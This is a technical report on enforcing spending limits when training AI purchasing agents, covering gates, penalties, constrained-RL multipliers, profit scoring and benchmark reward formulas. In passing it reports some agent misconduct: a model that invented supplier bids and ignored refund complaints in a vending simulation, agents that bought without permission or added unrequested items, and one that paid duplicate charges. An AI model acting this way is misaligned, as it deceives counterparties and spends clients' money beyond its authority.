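# Spending Limits, Cost Penalties and Profit Scores in the Training of AI Purchasing Agents

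## What a simulated budget is and the three ways to make it bind

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can commit money by calling tools such as search, order and pay. People use these agents to shop, to book travel and, experimentally, to run small businesses. Developers train and test them largely in simulations, where the shop is a program and the money is a number that the program stores. That number has no effect on the agent's behavior by itself, so a designer who wants the agent to respect a budget has to attach a consequence to it. There are three main ways to do this. A hard limit makes overspending impossible or worthless. A cost penalty subtracts points from the agent's score for spending. Profit scoring rates the agent by the money it has left at the end.

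### One task in a simulated shop

Suppose a user tells an agent in a simulated shop to buy a computer monitor for at most $100. The environment consists of the actions the agent can take and everything that determines their effects, including the catalogue, the prices and the account with $100 in it. The tools might be a search box, a function that opens a product page, a basket and a payment function. Barber and Denain describe a similar environment in a survey, written for the research group Epoch AI, of the companies that build them. It is a copy of the Airbnb website in which an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. There, the agent receives a structured description of each page and responds with clicks and typed text. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a Chinese-language sandbox based on real products, both tests and trains shopping agents.

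A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The agent reads the instruction, searches, opens a few product pages, buys a monitor and reports that it has finished. A grader, typically another program, then scores the rollout, and this score is the reward. The simplest grader gives 1 if the agent has ordered a suitable monitor and 0 if not. The $100 budget then has no effect on the reward, because a $300 monitor also earns 1.

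Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In the group-relative version, now widespread for language models, the trainer runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, use groups of eight. If two of eight attempts end with a suitable monitor, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, and the update makes the actions in the successes more likely and the actions in the failures less likely. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.)

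Two features of this procedure are important for budgets. First, if every attempt in the group gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as Barber and Denain point out. Second, every action in a rollout receives the same credit, so an agent that buys the right monitor and an unwanted $15 cable gets full credit for the cable unless something in the reward lowers that rollout's score.

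### Why simulated money has no weight

When the rollout ends, the environment resets and the account holds $100 again. No real money has passed from a buyer to a seller. The developer does spend real money on training. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single training task, and cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Neither cost depends on whether the agent picks the $62 monitor or the $99 one.

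When an agent overspends outside a simulation, someone has to pay. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which deployed language-model agents overran a budget. In a typical case, an agent keeps retrying a failed step for a few cents each time and runs up thousands of dollars, billed to whoever deployed it, before an operator notices. Khan selected the cases because they were overruns, so they show that the failure recurs across independently built software but not how common it is.

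A human shopper also knows that $38 saved on a monitor can buy something else next week, but in the simulated shop leftover money has no later use. A language model may well have learned some thrift from its pretraining text, but group-relative training doesn't reinforce a habit that has no effect on the score, and it tends to discourage one that lowers it. The resulting waste is a mild form of a problem related to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as a top concern. An agent doesn't need to find any such exploit to waste simulated money, because the score doesn't count spending.

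### Limits, prices and profits

Hard limits come in two forms that look alike from outside and train agents differently.

A cutoff is a rule in the environment that refuses a payment, or ends the rollout, before spending can exceed the budget. For example, an order for a $120 monitor fails if it would put the agent over budget. If the agent spends $40 on accessories and can then no longer afford most of the monitors, its rollout scores 0, and training makes it less likely to buy accessories. But the training data never contain an overspend. Lamb and colleagues, who budgeted steps, tool calls and generated text rather than money, point out that every training rollout in their setup complies by construction, so compliance during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop without the cutoff. The test is to remove the rule and measure the share of rollouts that still stay within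 budget, which this report calls unenforced compliance.

The variant that only declines the payment could teach the agent a bad strategy. If a declined order wastes only one step and the agent can then order something cheaper, trying the expensive item first is a sound strategy in the simulated shop. With a real credit card that has a $5,000 limit, the same strategy would buy the $120 monitor because the card would not be declined.

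A gate works through the reward instead. The $120 order goes through and the monitor arrives, but the rollout gets zero reward. If another attempt in the same group bought a monitor within budget, the overspending attempt scores below the group average, and the update discourages its actions, including those the agent took after the money had run out. The agent therefore does go over budget in training, and learns that doing so gets no reward.

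However, a plain gate gives a score of 0 both to an agent that buys nothing and to one that spends $900. When no attempt in a group succeeds within the budget, all the scores are equal, so training does not correct the overspending. A designer can fix this by scoring overspending below zero, which turns the gate into a kind of overspend penalty. Neither a cutoff nor a gate distinguishes between amounts below the limit, so the $62 monitor and the $99 monitor earn the same score.

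A cost penalty subtracts some reward for each dollar the agent spends, or only for each dollar over the budget. The rate may be fixed, or the training procedure may raise and lower it until the agent overspends no more than a permitted share of the time (a Lagrangian penalty). If the penalty applies from the first dollar, the cheaper of two suitable monitors scores higher. However, a penalty does not strictly enforce the limit. If completing the task earns more reward than the penalty removes, going over $100 still raises the agent's score. If the penalty is larger than the reward for the task, the best-scoring agent buys nothing. The designer therefore has to choose how much reward a dollar is worth, and a simulated shop offers no natural rate.

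Profit scoring measures everything in dollars, so it needs no exchange rate. It is useless for the monitor task as it stands, because the agent gets the highest final balance, $100, by leaving the shop without buying anything. It needs a setting in which spending brings money back. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes such a test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and its headline score is its bank balance on the last day. A dollar saved there does have another use, because it can buy more stock. Anything that doesn't change the balance has no effect on the score.

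### Five parts of care with money

The user who asked for a monitor wants more than a total under $100. An agent that is careful with money stays within its authority, values money left unspent, checks what it pays for, deals honestly, and asks when unsure. An agent can fail at any one of these while doing fairly well at the others, so a single measure, such as whether it stayed within budget, captures little of how careful it is.

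An agent can stay under a price cap and still spend money without permission. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and orders one within the limit anyway. Google's payment protocol for agents would record what each party saw, which would help in a later dispute but wouldn't stop the order.

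Valuing unspent money makes an agent's spending matter even when it stays below the cap. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) puts abstract prices on an agent's own tools: 18 for a keyword search, 22 to read a document, and 260 for a deep-research assistant. An agent that hires the assistant for a question it could have answered with one search and one document wastes 220, even if the total is within budget. Some tasks in the set do need the expensive option, and an agent that refuses to pay for it fails them.

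The clearest example of checking comes from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), in which agents bought financial data with small sums of real digital currency. Two agents had the same task and a cap of $0.024. Each had made twelve purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked for payment a second time for the same company filing. One agent refused, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010 and spent $0.022 in total. The other paid the repeat charge and spent $0.013 in total. The benchmark passed the first agent and failed the second for paying twice.

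That verdict can be defended even though the agent that failed left its client with more money. An agent that pays anyone who asks twice is cheap only while the invoices are tiny, and the habit looks systematic. Across the benchmark's payment tasks, this agent paid all nine such requests it received, while the other paid none. The agent also cannot reverse a settled payment, whatever it learns later.

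An agent can earn a high profit while acting dishonestly. In a vending-machine simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored customers' complaints about refunds in the process. The score had no term for deceit, which harmed no one because the suppliers and customers were also simulated.

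*AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose agent filled a grocery cart from a photographed list and added four cartons of eggs, 72 in all, that weren't on the list. The investor checked out the cart, and the eggs arrived. When questioned afterwards, the agent gave no reason. This case is partly a breach of authority, because nobody had asked for eggs. A clearer example of when an agent should ask first is a monitor that comes with either of two connectors when the user hasn't said which one the laptop takes. Both versions cost $90 and fit the instruction, and the careful move is to send a one-line question before paying. In a simulation, that question usually uses up a step and earns no reward, and there may be no one to answer it.

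The duplicate payment helps show which of these five parts each formulation rewards and which it leaves untaught. Say the agent buys a $60 monitor and pays a $10 delivery invoice twice, for a total of $80. A cutoff allows this, and a gate gives it full credit. A penalty on every dollar deducts something for the second $10, but at the same rate as for $10 of useful goods, so an agent that paid twice for a $10 delivery still outscores one that paid once for a $25 delivery. A profit score would drop by $10, which better decisions can easily mask in a business that turns over thousands.

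*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It has models run a simulated online business for a year, and the model with the highest profit came 16th of 18 on the share of its purchasing money lost to fraudulent suppliers. The frauds were survivable because the inflated prices were still within the range that honest suppliers charge, or most of the order arrived. The ranking is based on a handful of orders per model and varies a lot between runs, so the exact place means little, but the model plainly didn't need good checking to make a high profit. Chen and colleagues caught the double payment because their grader compares each charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's own expense report. A grader that checks only the total can't tell whether the agent paid twice for one purchase or made two purchases.

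## What limits, prices and profit scores ask for in mathematical terms

Suppose the simulated shop stocks three monitors, and the grader now scores how well a purchase suits the user on a scale from 0 to 1. Monitor A costs $60 and has a value of 0.80. Monitor B costs $95 and has a value of 0.85. Monitor C costs $110, $10 over the $100 budget, and has a value of 1.00. An agent that buys nothing scores 0. The monitor that the best-scoring agent buys depends on how the designer enforces the budget.

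| Reward rule | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone, no budget | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | C |
| Gate at $100 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | B |
| Fixed overspend penalty of 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | C |
| Fixed overspend penalty of 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | B |
| Price of 0.004 per dollar spent | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 | A or C |
| Profit, if a value of 1 is worth $150 | $60.00 | $32.50 | $40.00 | A |

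*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay for tools out of a strict money budget. It writes the gate as the quality of the answer multiplied by a factor that is 1 if total spending is within the budget and 0 otherwise. C exceeds the budget, so its factor is 0 and the agent buys B.

Under a fixed overspend penalty, the agent can still buy C, but its score is reduced. C is worth 0.15 more than B, so the penalty deters the agent only if it is above 0.15. That threshold depends on what else the shop sells. If A and B were out of stock, the alternative to C would be an empty basket, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.00. If the penalty instead grows with the amount overspent, the rate has to be above 0.015 per dollar to make C worse than B, because C is $10 over the limit. A designer who sets one penalty for thousands of tasks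 can't check every threshold, so the only safe choice is a penalty larger than anything an agent could gain by overspending.

### A limit on average spending

Researchers usually state such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices: the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a budget, and its solution is the policy that achieves the following, where E stands for the average over many rollouts:

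maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ budget

The reasons for keeping cost separate from reward are largely practical. Most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, according to the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Many versions of the model discount later costs, which makes little sense for money. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a dollar spent at step twenty would count as 36 cents. The sums below use no discount.

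Limiting average spending, rather than spending in each rollout, changes the best policy because the agent may choose at random. If it buys C with probability *p* and A otherwise, its average spending is 60 + 50*p* dollars, which reaches the $100 limit at *p* = 0.8. The average value is then 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.96, compared with 0.85 from always buying B. No other policy within the limit has a higher average value, but this one goes over $100 in four out of five rollouts.

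Such mixtures are typical of the formulation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises, so one budget requires at most one extra option. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to find the two options. The method plots each option by its cost and value, draws the upper edge of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and mixes the two corners on either side of the budget. At $95, mixing A and C gives a value of 0.94, while B gives only 0.85, so the optimal policy never buys B.

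Trainers usually solve the problem by turning the budget into a price. They form the Lagrangian, in which the multiplier λ is a number of reward points per dollar:

L = E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − budget), with λ ≥ 0

This works because λ can be treated as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then makes L as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the average reward. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ without limit. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sauté RL*.

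In practice, designers reverse the order by fixing λ first and then finding the best policy for it. Because averages add up, E[reward] − λE[cost] is the average of (reward − λ × cost), and the remaining term, λ × budget, is the same for every policy. The constrained problem becomes an ordinary one in which every dollar spent subtracts λ points. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of stating a constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and give this fit with ordinary rewards as a reason average-cost limits are popular. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the constrained problem and its price-based counterpart, written as linear programs, have the same optimal value, so reversing the order loses nothing.

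In the shop, the right λ makes A and C equally good. Setting 0.80 − 60λ equal to 1.00 − 110λ gives λ = 0.20/50 = 0.004 per dollar, and both monitors then score 0.56. If λ is lower, the agent always buys C. If λ is between 0.004 and about 0.013, it always buys A, and above that it buys nothing. B is never the best choice, because it beats A only when λ is below about 0.0014 and beats C only when λ is above 0.01.

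Training has to find λ by trial. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(E[cost] − budget), so a trainer who wants to lower L moves λ in the direction of the overspend, by a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − budget))

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a typical algorithm, which alternates between this update and improving the policy. If η = 0.0001, λ starts at zero and the agent always makes the best-scoring purchase, it first buys C and spends $10 too much, which raises λ by 0.001. After four rounds λ is 0.004 and the monitors tie. If the tie goes to A, the agent spends $40 less than the budget, λ drops back to zero, and the cycle starts again. Over the cycle the agent buys C four times in five, as the theory requires, but it never has a policy that mixes the two, so a developer who stops in the third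 round gets an agent that always overspends.

Real training shifts probabilities gradually, which can reduce these swings. Enforcement is still indirect, as *CSPO* (2026) notes of the classical method, because the multiplier grows only as violations accumulate. The final price also doesn't determine the right mixture, since every mixture of A and C scores 0.56 at 0.004 per dollar. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards can induce the desired policy.

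### Averages, probabilities and single rollouts

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the standard limit applies to expected cost and doesn't guarantee that any particular rollout stays under it. One user's agent spending $60 can offset another's spending $110 in the average, but this doesn't help the second user. The paper also has a safety theorem that holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ". This is the probability that the limit on average cost holds throughout learning, not a bound on how often the agent overspends.

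An agent can meet an average limit and still overspend in some runs, even when nothing is random. Sootla and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on accumulated safety cost. Two standard methods with average limits learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was acceptable, but individual rollouts varied widely.

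Budgets of different sizes make the problem worse. Suppose half of the users have $100 and half have $200, and the designer requires only that average spending stay below the average budget of $150. An agent that buys C for everyone spends $110 on average, which meets this requirement but overspends for every user who has $100. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by giving each budget its own constraint, so that underspending on a large budget can't offset overspending on a small one.

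Their constraint also limits something other than average spending, namely the probability of going over:

P(cost > budget) ≤ δ

With δ at 5%, the best policy in the shop buys C 5% of the time and B otherwise, for a value of 0.8575. B is again part of the best policy because the constraint now depends only on whether the bill exceeds $100. The Lagrangian method still applies, since the probability of overspending is the average of a variable that is 1 when the agent overspends and 0 when it doesn't. The multiplier is now a penalty for each overspend, and it settles at 0.15, where B and C tie. A fixed overspend penalty can thus be the solution of a constrained problem, provided that its size is found through training. Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty, so they don't claim that their method always reaches the permitted rate.

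A designer could try to keep the simpler limit on average spending and tighten it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable average constraint can imply a probability constraint, although the two are not equivalent. When the cost is spending itself, the general guarantee is very weak. By Markov's inequality, the chance of spending more than $100 is at most the average spending divided by 100, so keeping that chance to 5% or less by this guarantee alone would require an average of $5. In the shop, the designer would have to lower the average limit to $60 before the agent stopped buying C, and it would then always buy A. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a policy that is optimal for an average or probability constraint can break a strict limit by any amount, and that one trained on a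 smaller budget to make it comply can be arbitrarily far from the best.

Probability constraints are harder to work with than constraints on the average. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that they depend on how the total cost is distributed around the limit, so a small error in the model can make an acceptable policy unacceptable. Suppose B comes with a delivery fee that is equally likely to be any amount from $3 to $7. Its average total is exactly $100, which satisfies a limit on the average, but it exceeds the limit half the time. If every fee is a dollar higher than the designer assumed, it exceeds the limit three quarters of the time. A probability constraint also counts a $110 order and a $900 order as the same violation.

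The strictest version requires every rollout to stay within the budget:

P(cost ≤ budget) = 1

Only A and B qualify, and the agent buys B. McMahan and Zhu study a slightly stronger form, the anytime constraint, under which the running total may never exceed the budget. The difference matters when refunds are possible. An agent that orders A and B for $155, compares them and returns B ends at $60, but its running total exceeded the budget before the refund. Randomisation brings no benefit under an anytime constraint, because every randomised policy has a deterministic counterpart that never has a higher running total and achieves at least the same value.

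A strict limit makes the best policy harder to find. Under an average limit, the achievable value rises by 0.004 with each additional dollar of budget between $60 and $110, but under a strict limit it jumps from 0.85 at $109.99 to 1.00 at $110. McMahan and Zhu show that such jumps rule out standard methods such as linear programming, and that finding the best policy is as hard as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The problem is manageable when costs don't need many digits. For example, a running total in whole cents between zero and $100 has only 10,001 possible values. The hardness result also concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to fail with an ordinary shopping basket.

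They also identify a problem in some earlier work that ends a rollout as soon as the agent breaks its budget. If the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, it loses nothing by risking a last purchase. For example, an agent that has bought A and has $40 left may as well try to buy an accessory of uncertain price, because at worst it ends a rollout that was nearly over. A gate removes this incentive by also cancelling the earlier reward when the agent breaks its budget.

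### Showing the agent what is left

Now suppose the agent must first buy an adapter, which costs $3 half the time and $10 the other half. After the $3 adapter it has $97 left and can afford B. After the $10 adapter it has $90 left and can afford only A. An agent that can see its balance buys B in the first case and A in the second, so it averages 0.825 and never overspends. An agent that can't see its balance has to make the same choice in both cases. If it always buys A, it gets 0.80. If it always buys B, it overspends half the time and averages 0.425 under a gate.

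McMahan and Zhu prove that, under a strict limit, any policy that ignores what it has already spent must either act cautiously or risk exceeding the limit. Such a policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that tracks its spending, even in a problem with one state and two steps.

The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. In a budgeted Markov decision process, the policy takes the budget as an input and chooses both an action and how much budget to pass on to the next step. One trained policy can then serve a range of budgets, whereas in an ordinary constrained process the budget must be set before training starts. Carrara and colleagues extended this approach to large problems with neural networks and tested it on simulated dialogue and driving. They observed that their procedure converged but could not prove that it always does. Their limit still applies to average cost,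 so the policy can overspend even though it takes the budget into account. With $100 to spend, it would buy C with probability (100 − 60)/(110 − 60), the same 80% as before.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to determine whether a state is feasible. For example, an agent that still needs to buy a monitor is in a feasible state with $90 left but an infeasible one with $50.

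Sootla and colleagues combined a visible budget with a limit on every rollout. Their method, Sauté, gives the agent a variable *z* that starts at the budget and falls with each cost. With no discount, the rule is:

next *z* = *z* − cost

Once *z* is below zero, a large penalty *n* replaces the normal score at every step. If *n* were infinite, any policy with a finite average score would stay within the budget with probability 1. A computer needs a finite *n*, which makes the guarantee approximate. All the evaluated rollouts stayed within the limit in the authors' pendulum swing-up tests, but a few exceeded it in a harder robot navigation task. Raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations on the double pendulum, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which the authors attributed to numerical problems. The method doesn't prevent violations during training.

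One of their experiments tested the effect of showing the agent its budget. When they removed *z* from the agent's observations in the double-pendulum task, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse, like a shopper who always buys A to be safe. Removing *z* made little difference in the swing-up task. Every rollout there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount by any given step and didn't need to see *z*.

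A language model could usually add up the prices it has paid from its transcript, but Lamb and colleagues' environment also states the total and remaining budget at every turn. They didn't train agents without that feedback, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Feedback alone is not enough to keep models within budget. When Liu and colleagues reported the budget to off-the-shelf models after each tool call, strong models still frequently overspent by retrying failed calls and exploring without result. More advanced reasoning models complied better, but only by becoming too cautious to solve many of the tasks that the budget allowed.

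### Profit as a fixed price on money

Profit scoring also requires knowing how many dollars a good purchase is worth to the client. If a value of 1 is worth $150, the profit on each monitor is 150 × value − cost. Dividing by 150, which doesn't affect the ranking, gives value − cost/150. This is the priced reward from the Lagrangian with λ fixed at 1/150, or about 0.0067 per dollar. The only difference is that the Lagrangian update adjusts λ until average spending meets the budget, while profit scoring sets λ from the client's valuation and doesn't use the $100 budget.

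At $150 per unit of value, the agent buys A, for a profit of $60. A gate trains the agent to buy B instead, which costs $35 more and adds 0.05 of value, worth $7.50. This leaves the client $27.50 worse off than buying A. A gate can't prevent this loss because it gives no value to money saved below the limit.

But C's profit of $40 also beats B's $32.50, so if A is out of stock, an agent trained on profit buys C and breaks the limit even though B is permitted. With a richer client, for whom a value of 1 is worth $300, the profits for A, B and C are $180, $160 and $190, and the agent buys C even when A is in stock. The agent switches from A to C at $250, where the price per dollar is again 0.004.

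The client may have good reasons for a $100 limit even though C is the better bargain. The money may belong to an employer, or the rent may be due. A profit score has no term for whether the agent was allowed to spend the money. A simulated business whose account can't go below zero has a hard limit on funds, but an agent with $5,000 in the account may still have permission to spend only $100.

An overspend penalty doesn't represent authority either, because it turns a prohibition into a deduction from the score. When prices are certain, a penalty above 1 has the same effect as a prohibition, because no purchase is worth more than 1 and any overspend is therefore worse than buying nothing. When prices are uncertain, the size of the penalty also determines how much risk the agent will take. Suppose an unexpected fee takes B over the limit one time in twenty. B's average score is then 0.85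 − 0.05*n*, where *n* is the penalty, and the agent prefers B to A if *n* is below 1. A penalty of 2 makes it buy A, which is right if the client wanted no overspending at all but too cautious if the client would accept it on rare occasions.

### Limits that give money a value

The simplest way to make a hard limit reward savings is to add a tie-break. Carrara and colleagues define the best policy as the cheapest of those that maximise value within the budget. In the earlier case of two monitors that suit the user equally well, this rule selects the $62 one over the $99 one. It doesn't help with A and B, because their values differ by 0.05.

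A designer can go further and put a price on all spending inside a strict limit:

maximise E[reward − λ × cost] subject to cost ≤ budget in every rollout

The limit then excludes C at any price, and the price decides between A and B. The client who values a perfect monitor at $150 gets A. So does the client at $300, for whom a profit score alone would have led to C. B is the right choice only for a client who puts the figure above $700, since B charges $35 for an extra 0.05. This combination represents both what the agent may spend and what a saved dollar is worth. (Lamb and colleagues also combine two penalties, one for how often the agent overspends and one for by how much, but neither gives any value to money below the limit.)

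*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind in a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The agent that edits the working part of the graph makes a change only if budget remains and the change's estimated usefulness exceeds its cost times a price. The operator can run the same trained model under hard caps or fixed prices. Training limits only the average number of edits and steps and the average context length in tokens, so only the hard caps make the limits strict. The same applies to agents that handle money. Lamb and colleagues conclude from their imperfect compliance rates that a strict budget in deployment still needs a cutoff.

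The combined rule requires the designer to find λ, but few users could say what a perfect monitor is worth to them. When many purchases share one budget, the budget determines λ. Suppose the user needs five monitors and sets a hard cap of $500 on the total. The best plan is to buy C four times and A once, which costs exactly $500 and has a total value of 4.80. Buying B five times costs $475 and has a total value of 4.25. The best plan is the 80/20 mixture again, which is allowed here because the user capped the total rather than each order.

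An extra $50 would replace the one A with another C and add 0.20 in task value, or 0.004 per dollar. This is the shadow price of the budget, the task value that one more dollar would add, and it equals the multiplier from the average-cost problem. (The figure spreads the gain over $50, since nobody can buy one fiftieth of an upgrade.) For a single monitor under a strict limit, one more dollar adds nothing unless it makes C affordable. If the agent has five to buy, it can't spend a dollar wasted on the first on the last, so even a plain gate on the total gives it a reason to save. Automated ad buyers use this kind of price to set their bids.

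The effect occurs only if the rollout includes all five purchases, with one balance that carries over. If the environment resets to $100 before each monitor, the shadow price disappears. Money left after the last purchase has no use, so with $535 instead of $500, the best-scoring agent buys C four times and then B. The remaining $35 can't buy anything else, and spending it on B adds 0.05.

Liu and colleagues considered dividing a tool budget by shadow prices but decided against it, because the method assumes that each purchase adds its own separate value. A tool call is often valuable because of what it makes possible later. The assumption roughly holds for five monitors bought for five desks, but not for a monitor, a wall mount and a cable, since the cable is worth nothing without the monitor. An agent that prices these items one at a time may run out of money after buying only parts that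 are useless without the rest.

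## How shopping and travel environments score overspending

The scoring rules of public shopping and travel environments give some evidence of what agents now learn about budgets. Some serve only for testing, but researchers have used several as training rewards. The rules treat overspending very differently. Buying a monitor that exceeds the price limit but otherwise suits the user perfectly earns 86% of the full reward under one formula and nothing under another.

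### The price check in simulated shops

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. An agent might have to find black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather for less than $90. It searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as size and colour, and clicks a "Buy" button, which ends the rollout. The reward is:

type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price check) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

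The price check is 1 if the product costs no more than the user's limit and 0 if it costs more. The type match lowers the score for the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat.

Suppose the user asks for a monitor with four attributes and two options for at most $100. Each of these seven requirements is worth one-seventh of the score, so exceeding the budget lowers the score as much as choosing the wrong colour. A monitor that has everything the user asked for but costs $110 earns 6/7, or 0.86, and so does one that costs $900. A $95 monitor that lacks two of the attributes earns 5/7, or 0.71, so the agent scores higher by overspending.

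For a given request, the overspend penalty is fixed, here at one seventh, but it shrinks as the user asks for more attributes and options. With nine of them, it drops to one tenth, so the budget counts for less when the user describes the product more precisely.

Yao and colleagues also report a success rate, which counts only rollouts with a reward of exactly 1, so an over-budget purchase always fails. But they trained their agent on the partial score. After the agent had learned to imitate human shoppers, reinforcement learning raised its average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100 but slightly lowered its success rate, from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent met the price limit more often but chose the right options less often. It also visited fewer pages, with the average per rollout falling from 9.4 to 4.8.

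Despite the weak penalty, the trained agent rarely overspent when the researchers ran it on the real Amazon and eBay websites. With 100 test instructions, its choices met the price limit 100% of the time on Amazon and 97% on eBay. However, the limits were easy to meet. The researchers based each instruction on a particular product and set the limit above its price, so an agent that found roughly the right item would usually be within budget. The result doesn't show what the agent would do if the better product cost more than the limit.

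*ShopSimulator* inherits this formula, with a category match in place of the type match, and compares it with a stricter one:

category match × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price check

Under the multiplicative reward, the $110 monitor earns 0 because failing the price check reduces the whole score to 0. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with each reward in four settings that differed in whether the agent talked to a simulated shopper and whether it received a profile of the user's preferences. The multiplicative reward led to a higher rate of full success in three settings and made almost no difference in the fourth.

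The multiplicative reward had a much smaller effect on staying within budget. In the simplest setting, the agent passed the price check in 82.8% of rollouts after training with the additive reward and in 85.5% with the multiplicative one. But a rollout without a purchase appears to count as a failed price check, and the agent trained with the multiplicative reward finished more of its rollouts. Among finished rollouts, the shares within the limit were 90.4% and 90.9%. In the other three settings, the multiplicative reward was ahead by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be noise. The untrained model finished only 61% of its rollouts in the simplest setting, but 92.5% of those were within the limit. Training taught the agent to complete purchases, but there is little sign that it made the agent better at staying within the limit.

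One likely reason is that a product of several factors is zero if any factor is zero. An agent that has matched none of the requested options scores zero at any price, so the price check has no effect on training in that rollout. A budget gate therefore gives a clear signal only when the agent is already fairly good at the rest of the task.

Both rewards also leave out how the agent came to buy, so it can earn full marks for buying the right product within the price limit even if it didn't confirm the details or the shopper had explicitly said no. In failed rollouts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, these two mistakes made up nearly 80% of the errors at the purchase step.

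Newer shopping rewards can leave price out of the formula. *ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that recommends products in conversation. The agent earns credit for a well-organised, persuasive answer only if the answer first passes basic correctness checks. These include product relevance and accurate descriptions, but there is no separate check for price. If a user asks for a blender under $100 and the agent recommends one for $140, the answer fails only if the grader decides that the blender doesn't fit the request.

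### Budgets in travel plans

In TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024, the budget is a pass-or-fail condition. A user might ask for a seven-day trip to three cities in Wisconsin for $5,700. The agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database and writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it meets every "commonsense" constraint, such as journeys not overlapping, and every "hard" constraint, meaning those the user stated, including the budget. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the test tasks.

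With so few passes, an all-or-nothing reward gives a trainer very little to work with. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, therefore added partial credit:

valid format × (share of commonsense constraints met + share of hard constraints met + all commonsense met + all hard met + everything met)

The last three terms are each 1 or 0, so the maximum is 5. Suppose there are four hard constraints and a plan breaks only the budget. It earns 1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.75, or 55% of the maximum. A second version of the reward drops the two shares, so the plan earns 1 point out of 3. A third version keeps only the final term, so the plan earns 0.

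| Reward rule | Score when only the budget check fails, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Additive shopping reward, four attributes and two options | 86% |
| Multiplicative shopping reward | 0% |
| Travel reward with partial credit, four hard constraints | 55% |
| Travel reward by group of constraints | 33% |
| Travel reward for a full pass only | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues point out that the three travel rewards have the same optimal policy, because every request has at least one plan that meets all the constraints, and that plan gets the highest score under each version. The choice of reward matters more for an agent that usually can't find such a plan, since it determines which imperfections the agent learns to accept. The first version gives an over-budget plan more than half the maximum score, while the third gives it no more than a blank answer would get.

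The stricter reward was also harder to learn from. After 500 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with partial credit passed 39.9% of the test tasks. When only a full pass earned a reward, all five training runs collapsed and the model passed none. This is the known risk of a plain gate when no attempt succeeds. A 32-billion-parameter model, which presumably got some plans right from the start, did about equally well with either reward, at 42.3% and 44.3%.

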